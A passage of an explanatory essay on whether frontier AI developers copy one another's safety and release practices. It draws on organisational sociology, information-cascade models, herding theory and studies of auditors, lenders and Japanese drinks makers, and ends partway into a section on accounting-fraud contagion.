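# Whether AI developers imitate the risk and safety practices of a visible leader

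## What counts as imitation, and how can it be told from a common cause?

The few companies that train the most capable AI systems watch one another. When one publishes a policy on dangerous models, or puts a new model on sale ahead of schedule, others sometimes do something similar soon after. Some people who work on AI safety hope for a race to the top, in which one firm's stricter safety practice leads its rivals to match it. Others fear a race to the bottom, in which the rivals match a weaker one. Both groups assume that AI companies imitate one another, but companies can also come to act alike for other reasons. The difference matters in practice because a firm that sets a good example achieves little if the others would have done the same anyway or were never paying attention.

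### The developers and their practices

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and made the technology familiar to the general public. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Google DeepMind, which Google formed in 2023 by merging its two AI laboratories, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became prominent with Llama, a family of models that it let outsiders download. Elon Musk, who had earlier helped found OpenAI, created xAI in 2023, and it makes Grok. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the leading Chinese developers. The American companies in particular have many ties. They hire each other's researchers, and Google is both an investor in Anthropic and its competitor.

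Developers might imitate either cautious or risky practices. Cautious practices include bringing in outside evaluators, offering a powerful model only to selected users, and publishing a safety framework, which sets out how a developer will test for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published such a framework in September 2023, before its main rivals had one. Risky practices include releasing models early, disclosing less about them, and weakening earlier promises. For example, a developer might start selling a model before publishing its safety test results, so customers and independent researchers have to use the model without knowing what the developer found.

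The visible leader is the company whose conduct on a given practice gets the most attention at a given time, so it can differ from practice to practice. After ChatGPT was released, OpenAI was the visible leader in consumer products, while Anthropic, a smaller company with far fewer users, was the visible leader in written safety policy. A third developer could base its release dates on OpenAI's and the structure of its policy documents on Anthropic's, so researchers have to examine who copies whom separately for each practice.

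A company imitates another when it adopts a practice because the other has adopted it, and would otherwise have adopted it later or not at all. The motive does not matter. A developer that rushes out a model because it fears losing customers to a rival's early release is imitating that rival just as much as one that admires the rival's judgement. A firm that planned to do something next year, but does it this year because a competitor went first, has imitated the timing even though it had the idea independently.

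The definition excludes cases with a common cause, where a law, an event, an adviser or a change in the market leads several firms to act alike without any of them copying the others. The definition is hard to apply because it depends on what a firm would have done if its rival had acted differently, which nobody can observe.

### Three pressures towards sameness

The best-known theory of why organisations grow alike comes from DiMaggio and Powell (1983). In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, they argued that the state and the professions had replaced the market as the main cause of bureaucratic sameness. Paradoxically, they added, once a set of organisations has settled into a recognisable field, managers who rationally try to change their own organisation end up making it more like the rest.

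Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, relates that part of the idea came from a scene Powell watched through a window in 1979. Brightly dressed students ran into the bathrooms before interviews with consulting firms and came out in white shirts and navy jackets. A student's navy jacket has several possible explanations. The recruiters may have insisted on it, the student may have seen that successful candidates wore one, or the school may have taught all its students that professionals dress this way.

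DiMaggio and Powell named these three processes coercive, mimetic and normative isomorphism, where "isomorphism" means sameness of form. Coercive isomorphism occurs when governments, funders or customers press organisations to conform. For AI developers, the pressure might be a law that requires a safety framework, or a large customer that will not sign without seeing test results. Mimetic isomorphism, the closest of the three to everyday copying, occurs when organisations that are uncertain what to do model themselves on others that seem successful or legitimate. Normative isomorphism occurs because staff and advisers who share training, networks and professional standards tend to recommend the same things wherever they work. A safety researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic brings along a view of good practice, and an outside evaluator who works for several developers may well give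 them all the same advice.

One of the cases that DiMaggio and Powell observed closely involved all three. WNET, a public television station in New York, depended on government money, which the Reagan administration was cutting. Harrison reports that the station felt pressure to conform so as not to upset its critics in Washington. It also faced great uncertainty, which is when organisations start to copy their competitors. WNET had many small, autonomous departments, and the consultants it hired recommended a more top-down structure. It ended up looking like any other broadcaster. According to DiMaggio and Powell, consulting firms spread a few organisational models across the whole country. An outsider who saw only the result could easily have concluded that WNET had copied another station.

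One of these pressures can also lead to another. Suppose a developer publishes a safety policy, a legislature writes the policy's main points into law, and every other developer complies. The first developer has influenced the others, but they are obeying a law rather than imitating it. This is encouraging for anyone deciding whether to set a good example, but unlike imitation by rivals, this kind of influence depends on a legislature acting.

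Two of DiMaggio and Powell's hypotheses concern when imitation should be strongest. They expected an organisation to model itself more on organisations it considers successful when it is less certain which means lead to which ends, and when its goals are more ambiguous. Frontier AI meets both conditions well. There is no agreed method for showing that a highly capable model is safe, so a developer cannot calculate how much testing is enough. Goals are ambiguous too, because a company that wants revenue, scientific prestige and a safe transition to powerful AI has no single measure of whether it is doing well. It may be tempted to follow a respected rival's conduct instead. If the hypotheses are right, copying should be common among AI developers. That is a good reason to look for it, but not evidence that it has happened in any particular case.

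### Why similarity proves little

Many studies claim to have found mimetic isomorphism. Barnett, Xiao and Zhou (2021), in *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism*, reviewed the main examples and found that in most of them, researchers saw organisations doing similar things and interpreted this as imitation. One study found that savings and loan companies entered new product markets when similar companies had done so. Another found that schools were more likely to start recycling programmes when more of their social peers had started them. A 1994 study of how firms choose auditors counted it as imitation whenever two peer firms had the same auditor.

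Researchers who study how practices spread have long distinguished between cases in which organisations all receive the same information from outside and cases in which they pick up a practice from one another. The two are hard to tell apart in the data, and hardest among organisations that closely resemble each other, because these are also the most likely to face the same laws, customers and shocks. Studies often report that imitation is strongest between close peers, but a common cause would produce the same pattern.

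Barnett and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, which was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world until the scandal over its client Enron, an energy company, destroyed it in 2001 and 2002. Andersen's clients left at around the same time because the firm was collapsing, and they had to leave whether or not anyone else did. Michael Jensen, who studied the episode in 2006, found that a company was more likely to drop Andersen when other companies had already dropped it. He attributed this to imitation instead, concluding that clients were anxious about their status and copied each other's departures.

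There is also some evidence that scholars have preferred imitation as an explanation for reasons of their own. In 1999 Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein studied how American articles on organisations had used the 1983 theory. By Barnett and colleagues' account, they found that researchers who saw organisations acting alike tended to attribute it to imitation and overlook shared professional norms and coercion, although the original theory included all three. Mizruchi and Fein suggested that American academics prefer to avoid explanations that involve power. Barnett and colleagues add that Mizruchi and Fein themselves largely accepted similar behaviour as support for the theory. Whether or not they were right about academics' motives, the pattern they found is a reason for caution in treating the number of "mimetic" findings as evidence of imitation. The same temptation exists with AI companies,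 because one lab copying another makes a better headline than two labs receiving similar legal advice.

### What Andersen's clients did next

The collapse of Andersen also allowed a better test. Clients had little choice about leaving, but they could decide which auditor to move to, so Barnett and colleagues studied only that decision.

If firms imitate one another under uncertainty, Andersen's clients should have moved to the auditors their rivals used, but if competition matters more, they should have avoided those auditors. An auditor learns a client's major customers, investment plans and research progress, and the more rivals it serves, the greater the risk that some of this information will reach them. Sociologists who study populations of organisations call this avoidance competitive exclusion: organisations that want the same resources drive each other apart. Because Enron's failure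 was sudden and came from outside, it removed most of the usual private reasons for changing auditors, such as wanting a more lenient opinion, which would otherwise make the comparison harder to interpret.

Barnett and colleagues studied 527 companies that left Andersen between October 2001 and August 2002 for one of the four remaining big firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers). They ranked the companies in each industry by assets and defined a company's rivals as the three just above it and the three just below. They estimated how the odds that a company would pick a given auditor changed if that auditor had served one of the company's rivals in 2000.

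They also controlled for the auditor's share of the client's industry, which turned out to be important because auditors with a large share were both more attractive to clients and more likely to audit the clients' rivals already. A study without this control could conclude that clients were imitating their rivals when they only shared a preference for an experienced auditor.

With that control in place, Barnett and colleagues found no sign that clients followed their rivals. An auditor that had served a client's larger rivals had slightly lower odds of being chosen, but the difference could easily be due to chance. An auditor that had served its smaller rivals had 17.5% lower odds, which is significant only at the lenient 10% level. The asymmetry makes sense if clients feared leaks, since a larger company has more to lose by sharing an auditor with a smaller one.

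Some clients did nonetheless move to the auditor of a smaller rival, which looks like imitation. Barnett and colleagues suspected that a large company might instead choose an auditor for its expertise, even though a rival already used it, and that the rival might then be pushed out. Of the 3,073 companies they studied that already had an auditor in 2002, about 5% changed auditors in 2003. The odds of leaving were 61% higher among companies whose auditor had just taken on a larger rival from Andersen, a result again significant at the 10% level. Taking on a smaller rival had no significant effect. A researcher who looked only at 2002 would have seen two competitors with the same auditor and could have recorded this as imitation, although the smaller one was disproportionately likely to leave in 2003.

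This study is careful, but its statistical power is modest. The margin of error on the estimate for larger rivals runs from a 24% reduction in the odds to a 13% increase, which rules out a strong tendency to follow bigger competitors but not a weak one. The data also don't show why the smaller companies left. Their larger rivals may have pressured the auditor, or the smaller companies may have chosen to leave because they worried about their own secrets.

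The result has some direct relevance to outside evaluators of AI, who also see confidential material and work for competing firms. A developer might avoid a rival's evaluator for the same reason that Andersen's clients avoided a rival's auditor. Competition gives developers much less reason to avoid similar safety policies, because two developers can publish nearly identical documents without either giving away anything valuable. The more general lesson is about method, since Barnett and colleagues got further than earlier researchers by knowing what each firm would have had to do anyway and by comparing firms whose rivals had made different choices.

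### Five checks for the AI cases

There are too few frontier developers for such a statistical test. The alternative is to examine each case in detail and judge which explanation best fits the evidence. Five checks can help, but none is decisive by itself.

The first test is the order of events, since a firm cannot copy what it does not yet know about. But announcement dates don't reliably show when firms made their decisions. A long technical policy that appears three weeks after a rival's was almost certainly under way before the rival published. A firm might also learn of a rival's plan early, through former colleagues or leaks, and imitate it before the rival announces it, or even publish first. A very short gap is therefore weaker evidence of copying than people tend to assume, at least for anything that takes months to prepare, though it is much more suggestive for a decision that takes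 an afternoon, such as moving a release date.

Shared arbitrary details are often better evidence of imitation than dates. Two developers might independently decide to test their models for help with biological weapons because it is a sensible idea. If both also divide the risk into the same number of levels, give the levels the same odd name and set the same unexplained threshold, coincidence becomes hard to believe. The check works only for details that have no good reason behind them. Even then, it can miss a careful imitator that rewrites the text, and it can wrongly suggest imitation between two firms that never looked at each other but used the same consultant's template.

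A follower's own statements can also be evidence of imitation. A company may credit a rival's earlier policy in its own, or an executive may admit in an interview that a competitor's launch forced the company to respond. Such statements deserve more weight when they are awkward for the speaker. Companies are likely to understate their copying of cautious practices, because they like to appear original, and to overstate their copying of risky ones, because their rivals' behavior gives them an excuse. Internal documents disclosed in court are better evidence than press releases.

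The fourth check is whether a common cause was present, such as a new law, a government summit with a deadline, a serious accident, a demand from large customers, or a technical advance that gave every developer the same new problem at once. A common cause does not rule out imitation, because a summit, for example, may explain why five companies published safety policies in the same month but not why the policies look alike. The common cause is a full explanation only if it would have been enough to produce the behaviour at that time and in that form.

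Finally, it helps to look at firms that were less exposed to the leader, perhaps because they sell to different customers, hire from a different pool or work in another country. A common cause is more likely if these firms did the same thing at the same time, while imitation is more likely if only the leader's close competitors did it. Such firms are the closest thing the AI industry has to a control group, but the comparison is rough. A Chinese developer is less exposed to Anthropic than OpenAI is, but it also answers to a different government, so a difference in its conduct may have nothing to do with imitation.

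### A worked example

Suppose a developer, Alder, announces on 3 March that outside evaluators will have 45 days with each of its new models before release. It calls this the "quiet window". On 4 April a competitor, Birch, announces its own 45-day "quiet window". Most newspapers report that Birch has followed Alder's lead.

At first, the order of events fits that account. Then a lawsuit makes Birch's internal papers public, and they show that its staff began drafting the policy in January and planned to publish it in late May. Birch had the idea before Alder announced anything, but just after Alder's announcement it moved its own forward by about seven weeks.

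The details are stronger evidence of copying. Birch's January draft gave the evaluators 30 days and had no special name for the period, and nothing in the papers explains why 45 days would be better. Birch's public statement thanks its customers for their suggestions and does not mention Alder. This counts only slightly against copying, because a company in Birch's position would rather not advertise that it had borrowed from a competitor.

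There was also a common cause. In December a government agency had said that from 1 June it would buy AI systems only from developers that let outsiders test their models before release. It did not specify how long the testing had to last. Two other firms help show how much this requirement mattered. Cedar competes with Alder for consumers and hires many of its former staff, but sells nothing to the government, and it did not adopt outside testing. Dogwood is based abroad and has little contact with Alder, but it does sell to the agency. It introduced outside testing in May, with a 20-day testing period and a different name.

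Birch did not imitate Alder in deciding to let outsiders test its models. The agency's rule is enough to explain that decision, because the adopters were the firms that sold to the agency, whether or not they paid attention to Alder. The newspapers were therefore wrong about the main decision. But Birch very probably took the length and the name from Alder, and most likely the date as well, so the rule does not explain everything. Alder's example mattered in practice because it gave the evaluators fifteen extra days with each of Birch's models.

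The conclusion still depends on small facts. If a footnote in the agency's guidance turned out to recommend 45 days, the matching length would no longer suggest copying, leaving only the name and the date as evidence. Without the lawsuit, an outside observer would have had little evidence beyond two similar announcements a month apart.

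## Why would a developer copy a rival's practices?

Birch, the imaginary developer in the last example, very probably took its 45-day testing period from Alder, but its internal papers did not include a reason. Its staff may have assumed that Alder knew something about how long good testing takes. They may have worried that customers would prefer the company with the longer test. The chief executive may have found 45 days easier to defend to investors than 30, or may have wanted Birch to look like a serious company. Copying for any of these reasons would count as imitation, but each reason supports a different guess about what Birch will copy next and what it will do if Alder gets into trouble.

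### Learning from a rival and keeping up with it

*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) sorts theories of business imitation from several disciplines into two broad groups. In information-based theories, a firm follows others because it thinks they know more than it does. In rivalry-based theories, a firm copies others to avoid falling behind, or to keep competition from becoming fiercer, because when two firms match each other's moves, neither has a lead that the other must fight to win back.

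A developer may copy a rival to keep up without believing that the rival is right. Suppose its safety staff think a new model takes at least eight weeks to test properly, and the rival releases one after four. The developer may cut its own testing to four weeks while still thinking the rival is reckless. Better evidence about testing would not reverse that decision, because the developer already thinks four weeks is too short, but an enforceable agreement that both companies test for eight weeks might. If the developer had cut its testing because it thought the rival knew better, the evidence could be enough to make it test for longer.

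Which firm a developer copies may also depend on which of the two motives it has. *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?*, a study of new products in the Japanese soft-drink industry, contrasts theories in which firms mimic others with comparable resources, to soften rivalry or reduce risk, with theories in which copying saves firms the work of finding things out themselves. A firm that wants to avoid that work should copy whoever seems well informed, whether or not they compete for the same customers. A developer is therefore probably keeping up with rivals if it matches only its nearest competitor, and probably learning if it borrows from a company in a quite different market.

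A company can copy a rival for different reasons at the same time. *When mimicry leads to divergence* criticises earlier models of how practices spread for treating each firm as a single actor making a yes-or-no choice, when a firm's internal structure also shapes its strategy. A product team might match a rival's release date for fear of losing customers, while the safety team adopts one of that rival's tests because it trusts the researchers who designed it.

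### How a cascade starts

Firms that copy a rival because it may know more can each be acting sensibly and still lead the whole industry to the wrong answer. Economists call this an information cascade, in which later movers follow earlier ones and ignore their own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee published one model of it in 1992, and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presented another.

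*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes Banerjee's model as a search for one right point on a line, where a near miss earns nothing. Some people have no information, and others have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless, but they don't know which. An earlier person's choice might be exactly right, so a later person can do better by picking the same point than by picking one close to it. As a result, a crowd can gather at a point that came from a worthless tip.

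To illustrate the other model, suppose three developers, Ash, Beech and Chestnut, decide in that order whether to halve the time they spend testing new AI models. Before anyone investigates, halving is as likely to be a good idea as a bad one. Each developer runs a private trial that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each can see the earlier developers' decisions but not their trial results. A developer whose evidence is evenly balanced flips a coin.

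Suppose halving is a bad idea. Ash's trial has a 70% chance of showing this, in which case Ash keeps its long tests. Beech sees the decision and can work out what Ash's trial showed. If Beech's own trial agrees, which also happens 70% of the time, Beech keeps its long tests too. If not, the two results cancel out and Beech flips a coin, so it keeps them in half of the remaining 30% of cases. When Ash decides correctly, Beech therefore does the same 85% of the time, and the chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%.

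Ash's trial misleads it the other 30% of the time. Beech then also chooses wrongly if its own trial is misleading (30%), or if its trial is right but the coin toss leads it to the wrong choice (half of 70%, or 35%). The chance that both are wrong is 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases they make different decisions.

Suppose that Ash and Beech have both halved their testing, and Chestnut's trial indicates that this is a mistake. Chestnut knows that Ash's trial favoured halving and that Beech's probably did, although Beech may have flipped a coin. If Chestnut combines this evidence using Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, it should still put the probability that halving is a good idea at about 57%. It therefore halves its testing despite its own trial. It would have done so whatever the trial showed, so the next developer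 learns nothing from Chestnut's decision and is in the same position. However many developers follow, the practice still rests only on Ash's trial and either Beech's trial or a coin flip.

When Ash and Beech disagree, their evidence cancels out and Chestnut has to rely on its own trial, as Ash did. If *p*, the accuracy of each trial, is 0.7, the chance that no cascade has begun after four developers have chosen is only 4.4%. The long-run chance of a correct cascade is *p*(*p* + 1) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)], or about 75% for the same *p*. A developer that ignored everybody else would be right 70% of the time, so watching rivals adds only about five percentage points. If the developers published their trial results along with their decisions, those late in a long sequence would almost certainly choose correctly.

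### A slightly better leader can make things worse

Suppose that Ash's trials are right 71% of the time instead of 70%, and everyone knows it. When Beech's trial contradicts Ash's decision, Beech now trusts Ash's evidence over its own and follows Ash, and so does everyone after it. The whole industry is then relying on one company's trial, so it is right 71% of the time. Without Ash's small advantage, it would have been right 75% of the time. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues called an individual in Ash's position a fashion leader. They showed that everyone from the third mover onwards would be better off if the first mover were slightly less accurate than the rest, because the second would then act on its own evidence and reveal it.

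A leader who is right 95% of the time is well worth following, but imitation does damage when everyone follows a leader who is right only slightly more often than they are. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues mentions an old remedy from the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, where judges voted in inverse order of seniority so that the junior judges could not simply follow their elders. Nobody can impose such an order on AI companies. If anything, the best-informed firm is likely to go first, because it has the least to gain by waiting to see what others do. A developer's overconfidence may also help its rivals, because firms that overrate their own judgement tend to act on their own evidence and so reveal it to everyone else.

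Cascades break easily because they rest on little information, and one with a thousand members can be as fragile as one with three. Conformity does get stronger as more people join when people would be punished for deviating or when doing the same thing is useful in itself. In one of the 1992 paper's examples, the share of 84 growers in a New Mexico village planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, because it yielded three times as much. By 1949 the share had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse.

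Even a suspicion that circumstances have changed can be enough to reverse a common behaviour, because people go back to their own evidence and may settle on something new. In one version of the model, there is a 5% chance that the right answer has changed, and the common behaviour then reverses a little over 9% of the time. This seems relevant to AI, where a testing routine that was adequate for last year's model may not be for this year's.

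The rest of the model fits frontier developers only partly. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch looked for examples in which people decide in sequence, see each other's actions without hearing the reasons, and face no outside pressure to act alike. Frontier developers mostly decide in sequence, but they publish some of their test results and hire each other's staff, so they often know something about a rival's reasons. Rivalry is also nearly always present, because a rival's early release directly affects how much a developer's own release is worth.

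Cascades also require firms to choose among only a few options. When a firm can adjust a practice by small amounts, its own evidence usually changes its decision slightly, and later firms can learn from that change. A developer can set a testing period of 30, 38 or 45 days, but it either publishes a safety framework or doesn't, so a cascade is more plausible for the framework. The exact percentages are still unlikely to hold for half a dozen companies that know each other well.

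### Why rare disasters mislead imitators

The cascade model assumes that private evidence is right more often than wrong. That may not hold for a practice that does serious harm only occasionally. Suppose a practice has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in any given year. A company that uses it for three years has about a 73% chance (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) of seeing nothing go wrong, even though the practice is dangerous. The benefits, such as revenue from an earlier release, may appear within months.

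Three years without a disaster should do little to reassure a rival. Suppose the rival starts out thinking it equally likely that the practice is harmless and that it carries a 10% risk of disaster each year. After three years without a disaster, the chance that the practice is dangerous has fallen only from 50% to 42%. It would take 21 such years to get below 10%. A rival can learn faster by watching more companies. If five developers all used the dangerous practice for three years, the chance of seeing no disaster would be only 21%, provided that the risks were independent and nobody hid an accident.

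Firms mostly study the leaders, though, and the leaders are not a fair sample. Suppose that half of 100 companies use the dangerous practice and grow faster because of it. After three years, about 36 of those 50 are unharmed and ahead of all the cautious companies. The other 14 have been harmed and are no longer noticed. A newcomer that studied the ten most successful companies would find that all ten used the practice and were unharmed, and could easily conclude that this is how to succeed.

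Fang and Denrell (2021), in *Competition Shifting Leadership and Industrial Progress*, modelled an industry in which competition speeds up technological progress even if it doesn't affect anyone's motivation, because the leader changes over time and firms learn more from copying a diverse set of leaders. An industry with one long-standing visible leader would not get this benefit.

### What firms look at when they copy

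In *Modes of interorganizational imitation*, Haunschild and Miner (1997) distinguished three ways a firm might choose what to copy. In frequency imitation, it copies very common practices. In trait imitation, it copies organisations with certain features, such as prestige. In outcome imitation, it copies practices that seem to have worked well for others.

Haunschild and Miner tested these ideas on the choice of investment banker in 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. They found all three modes of imitation, each independent of the others, but outcomes affected which choices buyers copied only when those outcomes were hard to miss. One such outcome was the premium, the amount paid for a company above its market value. According to Stanford University's account of the study, buyers more often chose banks that had worked on low-premium deals, which buyers would normally consider successful.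 But they also kept choosing some banks with a record of high premiums, which Haunschild attributed to those banks being well known and successful.

Uncertainty made buyers more likely to choose banks that many others used, but it only partly strengthened the other two modes of imitation. The result therefore gives only partial support to DiMaggio and Powell, who expected uncertain organisations to model themselves on those they consider successful. Frequency imitation is also hard to distinguish from the effect of a common cause, since many buyers may hire the same bank because it is good.

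If AI developers behave like these buyers, risky practices have an advantage over cautious ones. A successful early release brings in users and headlines that competitors notice. When a developer finds and fixes a dangerous flaw before release, nothing happens that competitors would notice. Cautious practices will probably have to spread in other ways, by becoming common or because a prestigious developer adopts them. A well-publicised disaster would be the exception, because everyone would notice which precautions were missing.

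### Being wrong in company

Managers also have their own careers to think about. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers may mimic other managers' investment decisions and ignore their own information. This is wasteful for society, but it can be rational for a manager who worries about their reputation in the labour market. A chief executive who needs to keep investors' confidence has a similar worry.

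Suppose that half of all managers are able, and that able managers read the evidence the same way while the others guess at random. Two managers make the same kind of decision one after the other, and investors can't yet tell whether either decision was right. If the second manager agrees with the first, investors should raise their estimate that she is able from 50% to 60%. If she disagrees, they should lower it to 33%, because two able managers would have agreed. She therefore has a reason to follow the first manager even when she thinks he is wrong. Investors who expect her to copy will give her less credit for agreeing, but disagreeing may still look bad.

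Scharfstein and Stein claimed that their argument needs the assumption that able managers tend to have similar information. In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers in this model herd without this assumption, except in degenerate cases. A simpler reason may be enough to explain herding. If the first decision makes one answer look more likely to be correct, a manager who picks the other one is more likely to look foolish later.

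An AI executive may protect herself best by doing what most of the industry does. If she releases a model after a month of testing, as everyone else does, and something goes wrong, she can tell the board that any competitor would have done the same. If she tests for six months and loses the market, she has no such excuse. If six months were the norm, the same pressure would push her to test longer. Jeffrey Zwiebel, cited by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, showed that managers may stick to inferior industry standards when their employers judge them against their peers.

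Some managers risk less by being different. In the model in *The delegated portfolio management problem* (2009), financial intermediaries with a good reputation pay for their own information, while those with a poor one copy other intermediaries.

### The cautious middle

Firms also copy to look legitimate, as in DiMaggio and Powell's mimetic isomorphism, and some need to more than others. Phillips and Zuckerman (2001) argued in *Middle-Status Conformity* that firms in the middle of a status order conform most. Firms at the top feel secure enough to break with convention, and those at the bottom have little to gain by following it. Firms in the middle conform because they could still rise but could also lose the acceptance they have.

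The evidence comes from two markets, according to Stanford GSB (2001), the business school where Zuckerman worked. Among 516 Silicon Valley law firms over 50 years, those at the top and bottom were the most willing to offer family law, which has less prestige than corporate law. In 1996, less than 5% of stock analysts' recommendations were to sell, and the highest- and lowest-ranked analysts were the most likely to make them.

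This seems to contradict the portfolio model, in which a poor reputation leads to herding. The explanation may be that an intermediary with a poor reputation still hopes to keep its clients, while Phillips and Zuckerman's low-status firms have another audience to turn to. Prato, Kypraios and colleagues (2019), in *Middle-Status Conformity Revisited*, stress that the pattern depends on such conditions. Without another audience, firms at the bottom should conform even more. The pattern also requires ranks stable enough for firms at the top to feel safe, but not so stable that firms in the middle cannot fall. Phillips and Zuckerman accepted that this leaves "a rather narrow range of contexts".

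Prato and colleagues studied conductors of American symphony orchestras between 1918 and 1969. Among German and Austrian conductors, whose origins carried prestige, those with middling achievements conformed most. Among all other conductors, the most and least accomplished conformed more than those in between.

Even firms whose status is secure face limits. Phillips, Turco and Zuckerman found in *Betrayal as Market Barrier* that prestigious corporate law firms in Boston often took on family law but avoided personal injury claims, because their corporate clients would have seen such work as a betrayal.

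Frontier AI does not fit these conditions well. Anthropic was founded only in 2021 and xAI in 2023, and a developer's standing can change with its next model, so even the leaders may not feel secure. A less prestigious developer may have another audience, such as programmers who want models they can download and modify. If the theory does apply, the most eager imitators should be developers that large customers and governments take seriously but could easily drop.

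### When it pays to differ

Conforming helps a firm win acceptance but removes one way of getting ahead. Barnett and colleagues trace the disagreement over conformity to two schools of sociology, one that began with the question of why organisations are so alike and the other with why they are so different.

A firm gains by differing from its rivals when firms that make the same choice must share a limited reward. If four developers already sell heavily restricted models to banks, a fifth may earn more by selling a less restricted one to novelists. Even firms that learn from one another can end up better off differing, because each new adopter may make the practice less valuable to the next.

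A developer that uses strict safety practices to attract cautious customers may not start a race to the top. Its rivals could match those practices, as proponents hope, but they could also leave those customers alone and advertise their own models as faster and less restrictive. In that case, the developer's example would have led them away from strict practices. Rivals are more likely to match the practices if nearly all the large customers care about safety, because there is then little business to win from customers who don't.

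A firm may also benefit from departing from the leader's practices if its own evidence is much better than the leader's, or if it has reason to think that an industry-wide practice is based on very little evidence. If the leader has an accident, customers who want to leave may look for a company that did things differently.

The stock market gives private companies a reason to keep their strategies similar to those of listed companies. In *Corporate Strategy, Conformism and the Stock Market*, Foucault and Frésard point out that managers can learn from the share prices of listed companies whose strategies resemble their own. A private firm has no share price of its own, so it has more to gain by imitating. Consistent with this, they found that firms differentiate themselves more after going public.

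### What each motive predicts

The motives are probably easiest to tell apart when the leader fails. A firm that copied for information should drop the practice if the failure shows it was a bad idea, but not if the leader failed for an unrelated reason. A firm that copied to keep up still has to keep up with its other competitors. Managers who copied to protect their reputations may each wait for the others to drop the practice first, and a firm that copied for legitimacy can keep it and point to another respected company. Most decisions will involve more than one motive, so the predictions in the table describe tendencies.

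| Motive | Whom firms copy | Which practices they copy | Does copying stop when the leader fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Firms that seem to know more, even in other markets | Those whose merits are hard to judge, especially yes-or-no choices | Yes, often quickly, if the failure reflects on the practice |
| Rivalry | Close competitors with similar resources | Those that win customers, staff or funding, such as early release | Only if the competitive threat goes away |
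| Managers' reputation | The peers with whom investors compare them | Those that investors notice but cannot easily assess | Not while most peers keep the practice |
| Legitimacy and status | Respected firms, with middle-status firms copying most | Those that outsiders expect of a serious company, such as a published safety policy | Rarely, once the practice is standard |

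## Do firms in other industries copy a prominent rival, including its misconduct?

Whom a firm copies should depend on its motive for copying. Researchers have tested some predictions about this in industries with far more firms than frontier AI has. The results are clearest for ordinary business decisions, such as which markets to enter. Researchers disagree more about whether firms also copy a rival's misconduct.

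### Lenders, drinks makers and the firms they follow

Haveman (1993), in *Follow the Leader*, studied how American savings and loan associations, which take deposits and mostly make home loans, moved into new markets. She tested whether the number of similar associations already in a market, or the number of successful ones, predicted an association's entry. The associations followed large and profitable ones. She found only limited evidence that they followed others of similar size, and it came from large associations copying other large ones.

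A small lender that follows the largest ones into a market is probably looking for information or respectability, since it can't keep up with them. But large, profitable lenders may also be the first to notice that a market has become attractive, and the smaller ones might have entered a year later anyway. Haveman argued that entry would speed up as more lenders joined a market and slow down once it became crowded.

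*Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* comes closer to separating imitation for information from imitation out of rivalry. Shigeru Asaba and Marvin Lieberman, who later wrote the survey that sorted theories of imitation into those two groups, studied new products from 48 Japanese soft-drink manufacturers between 1985 and 1991. Manufacturers looking for information would be expected to copy the largest companies, which probably knew most about demand. Those trying to keep up with rivals would be expected to copy the companies most like themselves in size or original industry, such as beer, milk or confectionery.

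Drink manufacturers followed the five largest companies when deciding whether to launch a brand-new type of drink. Launches by companies of similar size or from the same original industry made no detectable difference. In established categories, such as canned coffee, manufacturers instead followed companies from their own original industry, and the five largest had no special influence. Asaba and Lieberman suggest that a large company's launch of a brand-new drink is informative because nobody knows whether the drink will sell. In an established category, they suggest, manufacturers mainly worry about falling behind a close competitor.

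Companies sometimes follow a better-known rival rather than the company that had the idea. Nisshin Seiyu, an edible oil producer with a small drinks business, launched the first honey drink in 1985, and it slowly gained popularity. Many companies entered the market only after Suntory, a much better-known drinks maker, launched its own honey drink in 1986. In 1989, 28 companies introduced honey drinks.

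Some of this similarity had causes other than imitation. Convenience stores, which sold about a third of Japan's soft drinks, changed their shelves every March and September and asked manufacturers for new products. Manufacturers also ran their own vending machines and needed many different drinks to fill them. These practices may help explain why Japan's ten largest companies duplicated each other's product lines more than twice as much as America's did. Asaba and Lieberman adjusted for the time of year and the total number of recent launches, but cautioned that a company might have launched a similar drink without imitating anyone.

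Asaba and Lieberman also mention research on other industries. A 1987 study found that smaller American chemical companies followed larger ones in expanding capacity. Knickerbocker argued in 1973 that companies match each other's investments abroad to reduce risk. In 1998, Gimeno and colleagues examined follow-the-leader behaviour in telecommunications companies' foreign equity ties. Asaba and Lieberman cite Gimeno and colleagues among the researchers who argue that some early movers are more influential than others.

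If AI developers behave like the drinks makers, the most prominent ones should influence the others most when a practice is new and nobody knows whether it will work. Close rivals should have more influence on routine decisions, such as when to release the next version of an existing model.

### When a rival admits to false accounts

Public companies sometimes have to correct accounts they have already published. Such a correction, called a restatement, often reveals that the company had overstated its profits. Rivals might take this as a warning, but they can also learn which accounting trick the company used and what consequences it faced. If the consequences were minor, misconduct may seem less risky than they had thought.

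Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015), in *Evidence on Contagion in Earnings Management*, studied 2,376 restatements that American companies announced between 1997 and 2008, leaving out companies that had understated their profits. They wanted to know whether a restatement made other companies in the same industry or metropolitan area more likely to start manipulating their own accounts. They called this contagion, the spread of a practice to other firms after it becomes publicly known at one.

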